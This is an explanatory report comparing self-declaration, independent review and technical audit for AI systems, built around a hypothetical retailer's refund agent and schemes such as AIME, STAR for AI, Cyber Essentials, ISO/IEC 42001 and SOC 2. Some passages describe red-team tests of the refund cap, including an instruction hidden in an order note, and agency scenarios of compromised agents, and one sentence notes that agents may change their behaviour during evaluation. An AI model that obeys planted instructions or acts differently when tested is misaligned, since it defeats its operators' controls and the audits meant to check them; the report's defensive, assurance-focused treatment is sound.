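# Proportionate assurance for AI use: self-declaration, independent assessment and technical audit compared

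## What is being checked, and the three ways to check it

AI assurance means giving people outside an AI system good reason to believe a stated claim about it. Those people might be a company's directors, its customers or a regulator. The claim might be as broad as "we manage our AI responsibly" or as narrow as "this chatbot cannot refund more than £50". The term comes from accountancy and later spread to fields such as cyber security and quality management, according to the UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024).

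An organisation that uses AI usually has controls, which are measures that prevent, limit or detect harm, such as a spending cap or a rule that a manager approves large payments. To convince outsiders that the controls work, the organisation can declare that they do, show its evidence to an outside assessor, or let someone independent test the running system. Each method has its defenders, while others argue that the depth of checking should rise with what a system can access and do.

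### Claim, criteria, evidence, conclusion

The most exact definition of assurance comes from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes rules for accountants. Under its *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the international standard for assurance on subjects other than historical accounts, a practitioner gathers "sufficient appropriate evidence" and then expresses a conclusion that should raise the confidence of people other than the party responsible for the subject. Assurance therefore has four parts: a claim, criteria to measure it against, evidence, and a conclusion addressed to somebody who did not make the claim.

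Criteria are the part that people most easily leave out. An assessor needs a claim that can be measured, such as "the agent issues no refund above £50 unless an employee approves it", rather than "the refund agent is safe". The UK government says that "without standards we have advice, not assurance", which may be a little too strict. *Types of assurance in AI and the role of standards* (2021), from the UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, describes two families of assurance. Compliance assurance compares a system with an existing standard. Risk assurance is an open-ended examination of how the system works and what harm it might do, so it can reveal problems that nobody had written a criterion for.

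The IAASB judges evidence by its quantity (sufficiency) and its quality (appropriateness). Fifty screenshots of a settings page are a lot of evidence, but they are poor evidence if the live system takes its settings from somewhere else.

A practitioner can give one of two levels of assurance, reasonable or limited. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and gives a positive opinion, such as "the cap operated as described". The risk is never reduced to nil, as the accountancy body ICAEW notes in *Limited assurance vs reasonable assurance*. For limited assurance, the practitioner gathers less evidence, accepts a higher risk of error and reports only whether they found anything to suggest that the claim is wrong.

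### First, second and third parties

Standards bodies classify a check by the checker's relation to the thing being checked. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), an international vocabulary for testing, inspection and certification, defines a first-party check as one performed by the thing's provider or owner. A check by a hired consultant is still first-party if the organisation controls the consultant's work. A second-party check comes from someone with a user's interest in the thing: a purchaser, a prospective customer, a consumer group or a regulator enforcing consumer-protection law. A third-party check comes from someone who is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the thing.

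ISO/IEC warns readers not to confuse these labels with the parties to a contract. Read literally, the definitions allow an assessor whom the organisation pays to count as a third party, provided the organisation has no control or authority over the assessor.

Writers on AI audits often define "third party" differently from ISO/IEC. Suppose a company builds a refund agent and hires a large accounting firm to examine it. Under ISO/IEC's vocabulary, the firm can be a third party. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) classes it as a second party because it works under contract to the developer. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls it an "external" auditor and reserves "third party" for people the company has not hired, such as regulators, journalists and non-profits. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) count anyone outside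 the team that designs, develops and deploys the system as a third party, which, read literally, could include a colleague from another department. Much of the disagreement is about who pays the assessor. According to *Outsider Oversight* (2022), some people would not call an assessor external if the company under examination pays the fee. The words "third-party" on a report therefore tell readers little unless they know which definition the writer used. The definitions below follow ISO/IEC's.

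ISO/IEC also has separate names for the statements that result from these checks. A first-party statement is a declaration. A third-party statement is a certification, or an accreditation if it concerns an assessor's competence and impartiality. Second-party statements have no specific name. None of these statements is in itself a legal guarantee.

### The three routes

In a self-declaration, the organisation states that it meets given criteria, and nobody outside checks its evidence. In an independent assessment, an outside assessor reviews documents and records, and interviews staff, to check whether the organisation meets set criteria, but does not test the system. In a technical audit, an independent assessor inspects the running configuration and tests how the system behaves.

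These definitions depend on what an outsider examines, not on how much work the company did. A company's engineers could attack their own refund agent a thousand times before a director signs the declaration, and the result would be well founded but still a self-declaration, because no outsider has looked at the tests. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, treats the scope of an inquiry and the independence of the person making it as two axes that can vary somewhat separately. A very specific test by the least independent person can still produce useful findings. The depth of a check therefore depends on how much evidence someone examines, how directly they examine it, and how independent they are.

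People use "audit" for all three routes. ISO/IEC's definition is broad enough to allow this, since it covers any process of obtaining relevant information about something and evaluating it objectively against requirements set beforehand. Both reading a policy and trying to break a payment system can qualify. The DRCF's *AI Assurance* (2025), from a forum of four UK regulators, acknowledges that people sometimes use "assurance" and "audit" interchangeably, but ties "audit" to compliance with laws, industry standards or internal policies. Kim and colleagues reserve the word for examining a system's outcomes, mostly after launch, and treat that as one element of assurance. *Auditing large language models* (2023) defines AI auditing narrowly as probing a system's outputs with different inputs, and broadly as also covering the organisation's development processes and quality management. A vendor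 that describes itself on its website as "independently audited" might therefore have had specialists attack its software for a month, or had someone read its procedures manual.

### Organisation, product, deployment

Checks also differ in their object, and a sound finding about one object can say nothing about another.

A check can cover an organisation's management, a vendor's product or a deployment. Management includes who is responsible for AI, how the company assesses risks and what happens after an incident. Management-system certification, for instance under the standard ISO/IEC 42001, works at this level. A vendor's product is the model or agent software that many customers buy in the same form. A deployment is one AI system as one organisation has set it up, with its model, instructions, tools, credentials, data and human approvals. *Auditing large language models* similarly divides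 audits into governance audits of the companies that provide the technology, model audits, and application audits of the products and services built on that technology.

A retailer could hold a certificate for its AI management and a long test report from its software vendor, and still have a customer-service agent with the wrong number in its refund setting. Both documents might be accurate, because neither assessor checked that setting.

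The UK's consumer regulator, the CMA, says in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that businesses are responsible for what an AI agent does just as they are for what an employee does, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover. Vendors publish little safety information that buyers could rely on. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected public information on 30 widely used agents and found agent-specific safety evaluations for only four. Of the index's 240 safety-related entries, 135 had no public information.

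### What an agent is, and where its risk comes from

A large language model takes in text and produces text. An AI agent is software that lets such a model act by turning some of its output into operations on other systems.

Suppose a customer writes that a £34 kettle arrived broken. The agent software sends the model this message, the retailer's standing instructions and a list of tools the model may use. The model replies with a request to look up the order. Ordinary software looks it up, using a credential (a password or digital key) that the order system accepts, and returns the result. The model then writes a request for a £34 refund, and the payment tool sends the money using its own credential. The model only writes requests and has no direct access to the order system or the bank. The tools and credentials determine which requests are carried out.

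Singapore's technology regulator, in the IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), separates two properties of an agent that follow from this design. Its action-space is the range of things it can do, which depends on its tools and the permissions attached to them. Permission to read a database, for example, is a much smaller thing than permission to write to it. Its autonomy is how far it decides for itself, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. (Finer gradings of both exist, under the names of action classes and autonomy tiers.)

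Neither property can be inferred from the model's name. Nearly all of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues indexed run on three families of models: GPT, Claude and Gemini. The same model can power a tool that polishes emails and one that pays invoices. The choice of model affects how often an agent misreads a request or follows a planted instruction, but the agent's tools and credentials determine how much damage a mistake or an attack can do. Six cyber security agencies from five countries write in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk they can introduce".

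### A retailer with three systems

Imagine a British retailer that runs three AI systems, all on the same model from the same vendor.

System (a) is a drafting assistant. Staff paste text into it and copy text out. It has no connection to any other system, so the worst it can do is produce a bad draft, which does harm only if somebody uses it.

System (b) is a customer-service agent. It reads orders and can issue refunds of up to £50 without approval. A member of staff handles larger refunds.

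System (c) is a finance agent that can change the bank details the retailer holds for its suppliers and can prepare or release payments.

The cyber agencies' guidance describes hypothetical scenarios similar to the second and third systems. In one, a company connects another supplier's scheduling component to its customer-support agent without reviewing what the component may do. An attacker takes over the component, uses permissions that the agent obtained at start-up and never had to renew, and moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. In another, a procurement agent has broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises one minor tool in its workflow gains all of that access, alters contracts and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent performed every action. The agencies advise organisations to use agents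 only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and system (c) is hard to reconcile with that advice.

### The refund cap, seen three ways

System (b) has one control that is simple enough to follow through every route. The retailer claims that the agent cannot issue a refund above £50 unless a member of staff approves it. But a customer with a faulty £80 coffee machine may be legally owed the full £80, and the CMA asks businesses to check that an agent's refund decisions reflect the amounts due. The criterion therefore also requires the agent to pass larger requests to a member of staff, because refusing them outright would satisfy the cap but might break the law.

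With a self-declaration, the outsider gets a statement signed by, for example, the head of customer service. It might name the system, repeat the claim and give the date. The outsider can't tell from the statement whether the signer watched the agent decline a large refund that same morning or is relying on what a colleague said in the spring.

An independent assessor asks for the documents and records behind the statement. The written refund policy shows what the retailer intends, and an export of the agent's settings shows what the limit was at the time. Past records show what happened. The assessor can sort six months of refunds by size, look for any above £50, and match each one to an approval. The most useful entries are requests for more than £50 that the agent handed to staff, because they show both parts of the control working. If no customer asked for more than £50 in those six months,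 the absence of larger refunds doesn't show that the limit works. The assessor may also interview the person who can change the setting and ask who would notice a change.

A technical auditor places a £60 test order and asks the agent to refund it. If the money goes out, the claim is false. If it does not, the auditor inspects the live configuration to find out what stopped it. The limit may be a rule inside the payment tool, which rejects any figure above £50 whatever the model requests. Or it may be a sentence in the model's instructions, in which case the cap holds only as long as the model follows that sentence, and a single refusal is evidence only about that wording of the request on that day. The auditor would then try other versions, such as an angry customer, a customer who claims that a manager has already agreed, or an instruction hidden in an order note. The cyber agencies also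 note in their guidance that agents built on language models may change their behaviour during an evaluation.

The auditor might also ask for two £30 refunds on the same £60 order. The retailer's claim, as worded above, is unclear about whether the cap applies to each refund or to each order, so the auditor could not tell whether paying both counts as a failure.

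## The case for self-declaration as the default

Supporters of self-declaration want at least a basic statement about every AI system a company uses, and they argue that only a declaration is cheap enough for that. A technical auditor who spends a day placing test orders with the refund agent learns about one system. The retailer has three, and a larger company might have dozens, some of which arrived as new features in software it already used.

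Supporters of self-declaration also argue that it makes an organisation take an inventory, because it can't declare anything about systems it has not listed. Somebody has to sign the declaration, which gives that person a reason to ask colleagues awkward questions first. Customers and regulators can later hold the dated record against the organisation, and a false declaration can bring legal penalties. They can only hold the organisation to its claims if those claims are specific enough to compare with what happened.

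The designers of Cyber Essentials, a UK government scheme for ordinary computer security launched in 2014, wanted it to have broad appeal. In NCSC's *Cyber Essentials*, Chris Ensor of the National Cyber Security Centre recalls that existing assessments could be "prohibitively expensive". The designers chose self-assessment, with an outsider validating the answers, because it could have a fixed price. They added independent testing for situations that called for more confidence. On this view, checking starts with a declaration, which need not be enough for every situation.

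The inventory argument has some support from users of that scheme. The *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), a study for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), reports that one large business said it had 500 to 600 machines near the end of their supported life. The business said it knew this only because Cyber Essentials had drawn its attention to them.

### AI Management Essentials: a questionnaire about the organisation

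DSIT drafted a similar self-assessment for AI, called AI Management Essentials (AIME). It was a multiple-choice questionnaire, mainly for start-ups and small and medium-sized businesses. According to DSIT's *Guidance for using the AI Management Essentials tool* (2024), it covered how an organisation manages AI, not its AI products, and did not lead to a certificate.

The questionnaire has ten sections in three groups. The first group, on internal processes, covers the organisation's record of its AI systems, its AI policy and fairness. The second, on managing risks, covers impact assessment, risk assessment, data management, bias and data protection. The third covers reporting problems and communicating with outsiders.

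In DSIT's *AI Management Essentials tool*, early answers determine which later questions apply. The first question is whether the organisation keeps a record of the AI systems it develops and uses. An organisation that answers "no" goes straight to the section on policy, while one that answers "yes" gets four more questions: how many of its systems are in the record, whether it has a process for adding new ones, whether it obtains documentation from suppliers, and how often it reviews the record.

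The retailer doesn't train models, so it would skip four questions about training data. It probably has no full record of its vendor's training data, so it would also skip a question about checking that data for bias. It would have to complete the fairness section, because DSIT counts chatbots among the systems that directly affect individuals.

Skipping questions saves time, but it gives the least prepared organisations the shortest form. A company with no inventory never reaches the questions that would show it what a good inventory involves. DSIT had planned to add ratings and recommended actions, which might have filled that gap, but it consulted only on the questions.

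The larger problem for anyone worried about agents is that DSIT asks almost nothing about what a particular system can do. The retailer could truthfully answer that it assesses the risks of all its systems, monitors them and has a process for repairing failures, and still have the wrong refund limit. DSIT also asks, yes or no, whether the organisation has "ensured" that all its AI systems are protected from interference by third parties. If a company's agent reads messages from strangers, a careless company would be quicker to tick "yes" than a careful one.

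The consultation ran from November 2024 to January 2025 and drew 65 responses, most of them favourable. Responsible AI UK, a network of researchers, called the tool a valuable first step for smaller businesses in its *AI management essentials (AIME) consultation response*. Most respondents thought that requiring government suppliers to use it would be a strong incentive to manage AI well, though they worried about the burden on small firms. Some pointed out that, if the tool were required, the government would need an audit mechanism to check whether the answers were valid.

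The government ended the project in its response to the consultation on DSIT's *Guidance for using the AI Management Essentials tool*, updated on 6 February 2026. DSIT will not publish AIME or require it in procurement, and it plans narrower guidance for small and medium-sized businesses that deploy AI. Organisations can still use the questions in the abandoned draft. DSIT's main stated reason was that one questionnaire could not suit organisations of every size and role. This is a criticism of AIME's breadth and provides little evidence about whether self-declaration works.

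### STAR for AI: scoring the answers

The Cloud Security Alliance, a not-for-profit organisation, runs STAR for AI, a programme for companies that build AI, deploy it or embed it in services they offer. The retailer would therefore more often read its vendor's entry than submit one. According to the Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI*, a company at Level 1 completes a questionnaire about its AI service and appears in a public registry, without a third-party audit. Publication gives the company some reason to answer accurately, since customers and its own staff can look for answers they know to be false.

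The questionnaire is far more detailed than AIME. Its questions follow the Alliance's AI Controls Matrix. Resilient Cyber's *Entering the AI Controls Matrix* counts 243 controls in 18 domains in the first version of the matrix. The current version of the questionnaire dates from June 2026.

Detailed questions don't guarantee useful answers. The Cloud Security Alliance acknowledges that the answers in its older Level 1 scheme for cloud providers vary widely in quality, and that customers have to interpret them. In 2025 it introduced Valid-AI-ted, a service in which a large language model grades the self-assessment and companies that pass get a badge. The AI version of the service grades answers for completeness, clarity and "governance maturity" (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025).

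The model grades the answers without access to the system they describe. Suppose the retailer's vendor writes, "The payment tool enforces refund limits, the head of payments reviews them every quarter, and two people must approve any change." This answer is complete and clear, so it would presumably score well even if it were false.

Companies can also learn to write answers that score well. SecurityInfoWatch's *Cloud Security Alliance brings AI-assisted auditing to cloud computing* reported that when the Alliance launched the service for cloud providers, members could resubmit as often as they liked and non-members up to ten times, with scores for each question sent privately to the company. Cloud Security Alliance's *Valid-AI-ted* adds that several vendors of compliance software will have access to the detailed scoring rubric. If an answer scores higher on a later attempt, the company may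 have improved its security controls or only its wording. The Alliance maintains that a pass gives assurance that the company took care over its self-assessment and reached a robust security baseline. The first claim is plausible, but the second needs evidence from outside the questionnaire.

Level 2 adds an outside assessor. Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* (2025) describes its first version, which required the Level 1 questionnaire, a Valid-AI-ted score and a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI. Assessors therefore examined a company's management system, while software graded its answers about specific controls. A company could answer "yes" for a control with minor gaps if it documented them and set a date for fixing them. Microsoft and Zendesk were the first two to qualify.

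The Cloud Security Alliance now offers several routes to Level 2. A company can extend a certificate for information security (ISO/IEC 27001) or for AI management to cover the matrix, or add the matrix to a SOC 2 engagement, in which an accountant reports on a service provider's controls. On the AI-management route, the Alliance describes the additional controls as "implemented and assessed". Level 2 is therefore an independent assessment, as this report uses the term, that builds on a self-assessment.

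### Cyber Essentials: the same controls, declared or tested

Cyber Essentials lets organisations certify the same five controls (firewalls, secure configuration, user access control, malware protection and security updates) by either self-declaration or testing. The scheme doesn't cover AI, but it is the closest thing to a natural comparison between the two methods.

For the basic Cyber Essentials certificate, an organisation completes an online questionnaire, a board member signs it, and an outside assessor reviews the answers and supporting documents. The review makes this slightly more than a pure self-declaration, but no outsider tests the organisation's devices. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests a sample of them. CyberSmart's *Cyber Essentials statistics* (2026) reports that organisations obtained 46,245 basic certificates in the year to June 2026, and that about a third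 of them went on to Plus.

Only 1.1% of applications for the basic certificate fail, according to the NCSC. This could be because applicants prepare well or because reviewing answers on paper misses most faults, and the failure rate doesn't show which. Marl International, a lighting manufacturer that the government's evaluators used as a case study, found during its self-assessment that it already met about 90% of the requirements. When it later applied for Plus, the external assessment revealed things that "weren't quite right". One company's experience proves little, but one would expect an external assessment to find problems that a self-assessment missed.

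Testing has its own weaknesses. *Important Update* (2026), from IASME, which runs Cyber Essentials, reports that a small number of organisations failed a Plus test, installed the missing updates only on the sampled devices, and then passed. Since April 2026, assessors have retested the original devices along with a new random sample, and organisations must apply every fix across the whole certified scope, as Jisc's *Cyber Essentials Plus* (2026) explains. An organisation that fails a second time now also loses its basic certificate.

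The director who signs the declaration now also acknowledges responsibility for keeping the controls in place throughout the certification period. Organisations must now finalise their answers before Plus testing begins, whereas previously they could adjust them after seeing the results. This rule strengthens the case for starting with a declaration, because the tester can check the machines against a fixed statement.

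### What the evaluation and the insurance figure show

For DSIT's evaluation, the firm Pye Tait Consulting surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never held a certificate. It also interviewed 33 of the holders. The results are mostly favourable. Of the holders, 82% were confident the controls had improved their protection against common threats, and 85% believed the scheme had improved their understanding of the risks.

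These are opinions, and DSIT admits problems with the sample. Certification bodies passed the survey link to their customers, so the sample was not random. The researchers did not match certified organisations with similar uncertified ones or try to count successful attacks. The uncertified organisations were about as confident in their understanding of security as the certified ones. The researchers put this down to likely overconfidence, which is a reason to doubt unchecked statements.

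One small survey result supports using short, concrete lists of controls. Of 53 organisations that held an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate but not Cyber Essentials, 42% said they met only some of the five Cyber Essentials controls. A certificate for managing security evidently doesn't guarantee that basic controls are in place, and a simple questionnaire can show when they are missing.

The best-known evidence for Cyber Essentials comes from insurance claims. In *A decade of Cyber Essentials* (2024), Anne W, the NCSC's head of industry assurance, reports that certified organisations are 92% less likely to make a cyber insurance claim than uncertified ones. The data come from the provider of the free insurance that accompanies certification. DSIT's evaluation found 80% fewer claims, using 2022 data. In DSIT's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a government minister cited the 92% figure as proof that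 the scheme works.

The figure can't show that, because careful firms are more likely to certify in the first place. Suppose that 1,000 careful firms make 2 claims a year and 1,000 careless firms make 25, whatever certificates they hold. If all the careful firms certify and none of the careless ones do, certified firms will make 92% fewer claims even though the certificate has prevented nothing. (These numbers are invented, and the real effect is surely not zero.)

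The evaluation shows signs of this kind of selection. Certificate holders rated how fully they would have put each control in place without the scheme, and the averages ran from 8.4 to 9.2 out of 10. If those ratings are accurate, certification itself changed little. But the researchers suspect that some holders rated themselves too generously. If so, organisations are poor judges of their own controls, which is a problem for self-declaration because it depends on that judgement.

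The insurance also distorts the comparison. The free policy covers only £25,000, and some holders told the evaluators that they already had larger policies, so they might claim on those instead. The evaluators describe the comparison group as uncertified organisations with the same policy. Those organisations presumably had to buy it, perhaps because they expected trouble. Anne W does not give the number of firms or claims behind the percentage.

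The NCSC has helped 554 organisations through a programme of free support towards Plus certification. Choosing them at random from eligible applicants would have produced better evidence, because the NCSC could then have compared later incidents at the organisations it selected with those at the applicants it turned down.

There is better evidence that the controls themselves work. DSIT's evaluators cite a 2015 study of 200 known software vulnerabilities as finding that the controls mitigated 99% of them. *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls* (2024) cites the same study as finding that 131 of the 200 were completely mitigated, so the higher figure presumably includes partial protection. The study covers what happens when the controls are in place, not whether firms that say they have them actually do.

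The published claims figures do not separate the basic certificate from Plus. St James's Place, a wealth manager, required Plus of more than 2,800 partner businesses and reported about 80% fewer security incidents, but it had no comparison group. The evaluation compares the two levels on one measure, the time buyers save when they check a supplier's security. Buyers estimated that they saved 22% (58 minutes) if the supplier had the basic certificate and 32% (84 minutes) if it had Plus. Buyers therefore trust a tested supplier somewhat more, but this does not show that tested suppliers suffer fewer attacks.

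The scheme's low price has not led to wide coverage. By CyberSmart's count, 3.26% of UK businesses with employees hold a certificate, twelve years after the scheme began. In a survey of certificate holders, 35% said they first certified mainly because a government contract required it, which was the most common main reason. Self-declaration can cover almost everyone, but probably only if customers or the government ask for it.

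### Two declarations for the retailer

On an AIME form, the retailer's drafting assistant and its refund agent would disappear into the same answer, "Yes, for all". A useful declaration covers one deployment at a time. The retailer's might look like this:

| | Drafting assistant | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Signed by | Head of marketing | Head of customer service |
| Access | Text that staff paste in | Order records and the payment tool |
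| Permitted actions | Write drafts | Read orders, issue refunds, pass requests to staff |
| Claim | It has no connection to any other system, and staff read every draft before using it | It cannot refund more than £50 in total on one order without an employee's approval, and it passes larger requests to staff |
| Basis | The IT manager checked the account settings on 1 December | The payment tool enforces the limit. On 1 December an engineer asked for a £60 refund in ten different wordings, and all ten requests went to staff. So did the second of two £30 requests on one order |
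| Not covered | What staff paste in | Instructions hidden in order notes, and the total refunded per day |

Self-declaration is enough for the drafting assistant because the assistant can do little harm and the claim about its connections is so simple that the signer is unlikely to get it wrong. The declaration could miss customers' personal details in text that staff paste in, but an outsider who inspected the settings would miss them too.

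The refund agent's declaration is good for a self-declaration. The retailer has settled whether the cap applies to each refund or to each order, and it has recorded what its engineer tried. But readers have to trust the most important statement, that the payment tool enforces the limit. The engineer works for the retailer and may not know the tricks a fraudster would use. The last row also matters because, with no daily limit, a trick that gets £50 out of one order could get £50,000 out of a thousand. Before relying on this declaration, a bank or an insurer would reasonably ask for the payment tool's settings and the last six months of refunds.

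## The case for independent review of evidence

A bank that asks for the refund agent's payment settings and six months of refunds no longer wants to take the retailer's word. It could read the records itself or rely on an outside assessor who has read them.

An independent assessor can catch mistakes in honest declarations. The head of customer service might declare that the agent cannot refund more than £50 but forget that it can also issue store credit, or an engineer might have set up a second payment account for the Christmas rush and told nobody. An outsider who asks for a list of everything the agent has paid out, by any method, has a good chance of finding both. An assessor can also apply the same criteria to every organisation, so a buyer can compare vendors without relying on each one's own idea of "adequate monitoring".

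Some important questions are also about people, such as who may raise the refund limit, or what happens if the warehouse buys a fourth AI system without telling anybody. No test of a system can answer them, and an auditor could place test orders for a month without finding out. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from a US government agency, lists several audit questions of this kind, including whether somebody with enough authority, who did not build or run the system, reviews it.

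The agency concluded that self-assessments are unlikely to be enough, because organisations may judge themselves more leniently than outsiders would. It also acknowledged that insiders have better access to the relevant material, and that pressure to show internal assessments to outsiders may make companies examine themselves less rigorously. The second point is a drawback of independent review, because an assessor who works from documents needs those documents to be candid.

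### Getting an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

The best-known independent assessment of how an organisation manages AI is certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. The standard requires an "AI management system", a set of policies, responsibilities and routines, not a piece of software. Companies that build AI and those that only use it can apply. *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* (Tamura, 2025) describes the steps from the perspective of Schellman, a firm that carries out these assessments.

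The organisation first chooses which activities and AI systems the certificate will cover, known as its scope. It then assesses the risks of those systems and their effects on people, chooses controls from a list in the standard, and records its choices in a "statement of applicability".

Anyone who relies on a certificate should read its scope first. The retailer could apply for its marketing department alone, which uses only the drafting assistant, and leave out the refund and finance agents. The certificate would be genuine but of no use to the bank. ICAEW's slides on the standard list a scope that is too narrow or vague as a common pitfall.

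Stage 1 of the assessment takes one or two days. The assessor reads the scope, policies, risk assessment methods and statement of applicability, and meets the people responsible. The organisation then typically has 4 to 12 weeks to deal with any concerns. If more than six months pass, it may have to repeat the stage.

In Stage 2, which takes three to nine days and sometimes more, the assessor checks whether people do what the documents describe by interviewing staff, watching them work and examining records. Suppose the retailer's policy requires the head of payments to review refund limits every quarter. The assessor asks for the last four reviews and receives two. The assessor records this as a nonconformity, a failure to meet a specific requirement, along with the evidence.

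ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for firms that certify management systems, sets the rules for what happens when an assessor finds a nonconformity. NABCB, an Indian accreditation body, reproduces them in a checklist, *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). The assessor must explain the nonconformity but may not suggest how to fix it. If it is major, the certifier must verify the correction before granting a certificate. If it is minor, the certifier only has to accept the organisation's plan for correcting it, so a newly certified organisation may still have known faults. Someone who did not carry out the audit makes the final decision on certification.

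The certificate lasts three years. An assessor returns at least once a year for a surveillance audit. According to Tamura, this audit takes about a third as long as the first assessment and often covers only a sample of the controls. On each visit the assessor must review, among other things, earlier nonconformities, complaints and any changes. The certifier may also visit at short notice to investigate a complaint or a change. A recertification audit follows in the third year.

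### What a sample of records can reveal

The first assessment lasts roughly 4 to 11 days and has to cover everything in scope, including policies, suppliers and impact assessments. The assessor might have only an hour for the refund limit, which is too short to read six months of records, so they take a sample.

In a typical example from the Cloud Security Alliance, the assessor lists the employees who left during the period, picks some of them, and checks that somebody revoked each one's access and recorded it in the ticketing system.

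An assessor can find no faults in a sample even when some of the records are faulty. If a share *p* of the records is faulty, a random sample of *n* records will contain no faulty ones with a probability of about (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If a company forgot to revoke access for 5% of leavers, an assessor who samples 25 records would miss the problem 28% of the time. At a failure rate of 1%, the assessor would miss it 78% of the time. To have a 95% chance of catching a 5% failure rate, an assessor needs 59 records.

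Random sampling often misses rare faults, which can be serious in a payment system. If 3 of the retailer's 6,000 refunds broke the limit, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of them only about 3% of the time. But an assessor can sort all 6,000 by amount in seconds, so there is no need to sample for that check. Sampling makes more sense when someone has to read each case, for instance to see whether the employee who approved an £80 refund had looked at the customer's photographs.

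The assessor also has to sample from the right list. If the assessor picks 25 approvals and finds a matching refund for each, this won't uncover refunds that nobody approved, because they don't appear on a list of approvals. To find them, the assessor has to start from the payments and look for the matching approvals. The list of payments also has to be complete, which the assessor can check by comparing its total with the bank statement.

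At the end of the audit, the assessor must tell the organisation that the evidence came from a sample and that this introduces some uncertainty. The written report includes a similar disclaimer. An outsider who sees only the certificate may not see either warning.

### What the certifier must be able to do

A review of evidence is only as good as the reviewer. ISO/IEC 42006, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), adds rules about AI to the general ones for certifiers. BSI, the UK's standards body, describes it as a response to problems including a shortage of qualified auditors.

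NABCB reproduces these rules too. Each auditor needs an education equivalent to university level and at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection. They also need at least one year of work related to AI, 24 hours of training, and recent experience of either ten audit days or three audits of management systems.

One year is not much preparation for judging an agent that pays suppliers, so the team as a whole has to make up for this. Its members must collectively understand the technologies and the type of business in the scope, and be able to trace a serious incident back to the part of the management system that failed.

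The most useful rule for outsiders requires the certifier to ask, before the audit, whether the organisation will withhold anything as confidential, such as source code, raw data or records of how well its controls work. If the certifier decides it can't do an adequate audit without that material, the audit cannot take place until the organisation grants access. Certifiers also must not sell advice about AI, security, data protection or risk management to the clients they certify.

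The rule on audit time suits agents less well. In the final draft of the standard, ISO/IEC based audit time on the number of people involved in the AI systems' life cycle, adjusted for other factors. Headcount is a poor guide to risk when two employees can look after an agent that can pay every supplier. Under the general rules, certifiers must also consider the risks of the organisation's products and activities, which may correct for this.

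### SOC 2: a date or a period

The retailer's software vendor is likely to offer a different document, a SOC 2 report. The accountant who prepares it judges the vendor's controls against published criteria for security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. According to the Journal of Accountancy, management asserts that its description of the system is fair and that its controls are suitable, and the accountant gives an opinion on the same points. A SOC 2 report therefore combines a self-declaration with an independent opinion on whether it is credible.

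For a Type I report, the accountant considers whether the controls are suitably designed on a particular date. For a Type II report, the accountant also tests whether the controls operated throughout a period, usually 6 to 12 months (Wolters Kluwer, 2022), and the report describes the tests and their results in detail.

Suppose the vendor hosts the payment tool, and one of its engineers switched off refund limits for a week in November to clear a backlog. The limits were back by 1 December, so a Type I report with that date could describe them accurately. An accountant preparing a Type II report for June to November might find the gap if they checked the log of changes.

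A Type II report is more informative than an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in one respect, because its readers can see what the accountant tested and which tests failed. But fewer people see it. Generally only readers who understand the service provider and its controls may use the report, so the vendor can't simply put it on its website.

Even a spotless report on the vendor would not cover the retailer's own settings, or December if the period ended in November.

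### An assessment designed for AI systems

Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University have designed an assessment of a single AI system, which is closer to what the bank wants. They set five requirements for it. The assessor should examine both how people build and run the system and what results it produces. The assessment should cover every stage of the system's life and everyone involved, including the people the system affects. It should give the assessor clear instructions and the organisation concrete recommendations. There should also be evidence that the method is usable and effective. The team says about two thirds of existing tools for responsible AI lack such evidence.

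The assessor interviews people in six roles, from the organisation's leaders to members of affected communities, and collects data, source code, models and documentation. The assessor then grades the system on 41 topics, such as monitoring and plans for responding to harm. Each topic gets one grade for process and one for outcomes, from "lagging" to "industry-leading". The grades lead to one of four overall ratings:

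1. The assessor had inadequate access to perform the evaluation.
2. Access was adequate, but the system falls short of baseline expectations in the industry.
3. The system meets the baseline, but there is not enough evidence that it follows best practice.
4. The system follows best practice.

The weakest stage sets the overall rating. A system with top grades for design, data, modelling and testing but a "lagging" grade for monitoring gets a 2. This is harsh but sensible, because an average would let excellent paperwork make up for having no way to switch the system off. A separate rating for inadequate access is also a good idea, because it stops an organisation from improving its rating by withholding embarrassing documents.

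Together, the two rules cause trouble for organisations that buy their models. The retailer can't show an assessor how its vendor's model was trained, so the rules, read literally, would give its refund agent a 1 however carefully the retailer ran it. Three of the six outside experts the team interviewed suggested changes for companies in this position, such as skipping or replacing some stages.

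The team tried the method on two systems and interviewed 11 people. A large company had already abandoned one of the systems, a tool for tagging business documents. The other, still in testing, was a tool to help a public agency allocate housing assistance. The interviews revealed problems that no test of the software would have found. The company's leaders had pushed for the tagging tool because they wanted to show that they were doing something with AI, despite little evidence that it was feasible. One of its designers said the project team was "building something that no one was asking for". In the housing project, an employee who would use the tool wanted to know its downstream effects but had no way to find out.

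The six experts judged the method from a short presentation, and most thought it was sound and easy to learn. Some warned that different assessors might reach different judgements. One expert could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to third-party assurance. In the trials, some interviewees without a technical background struggled with the questions.

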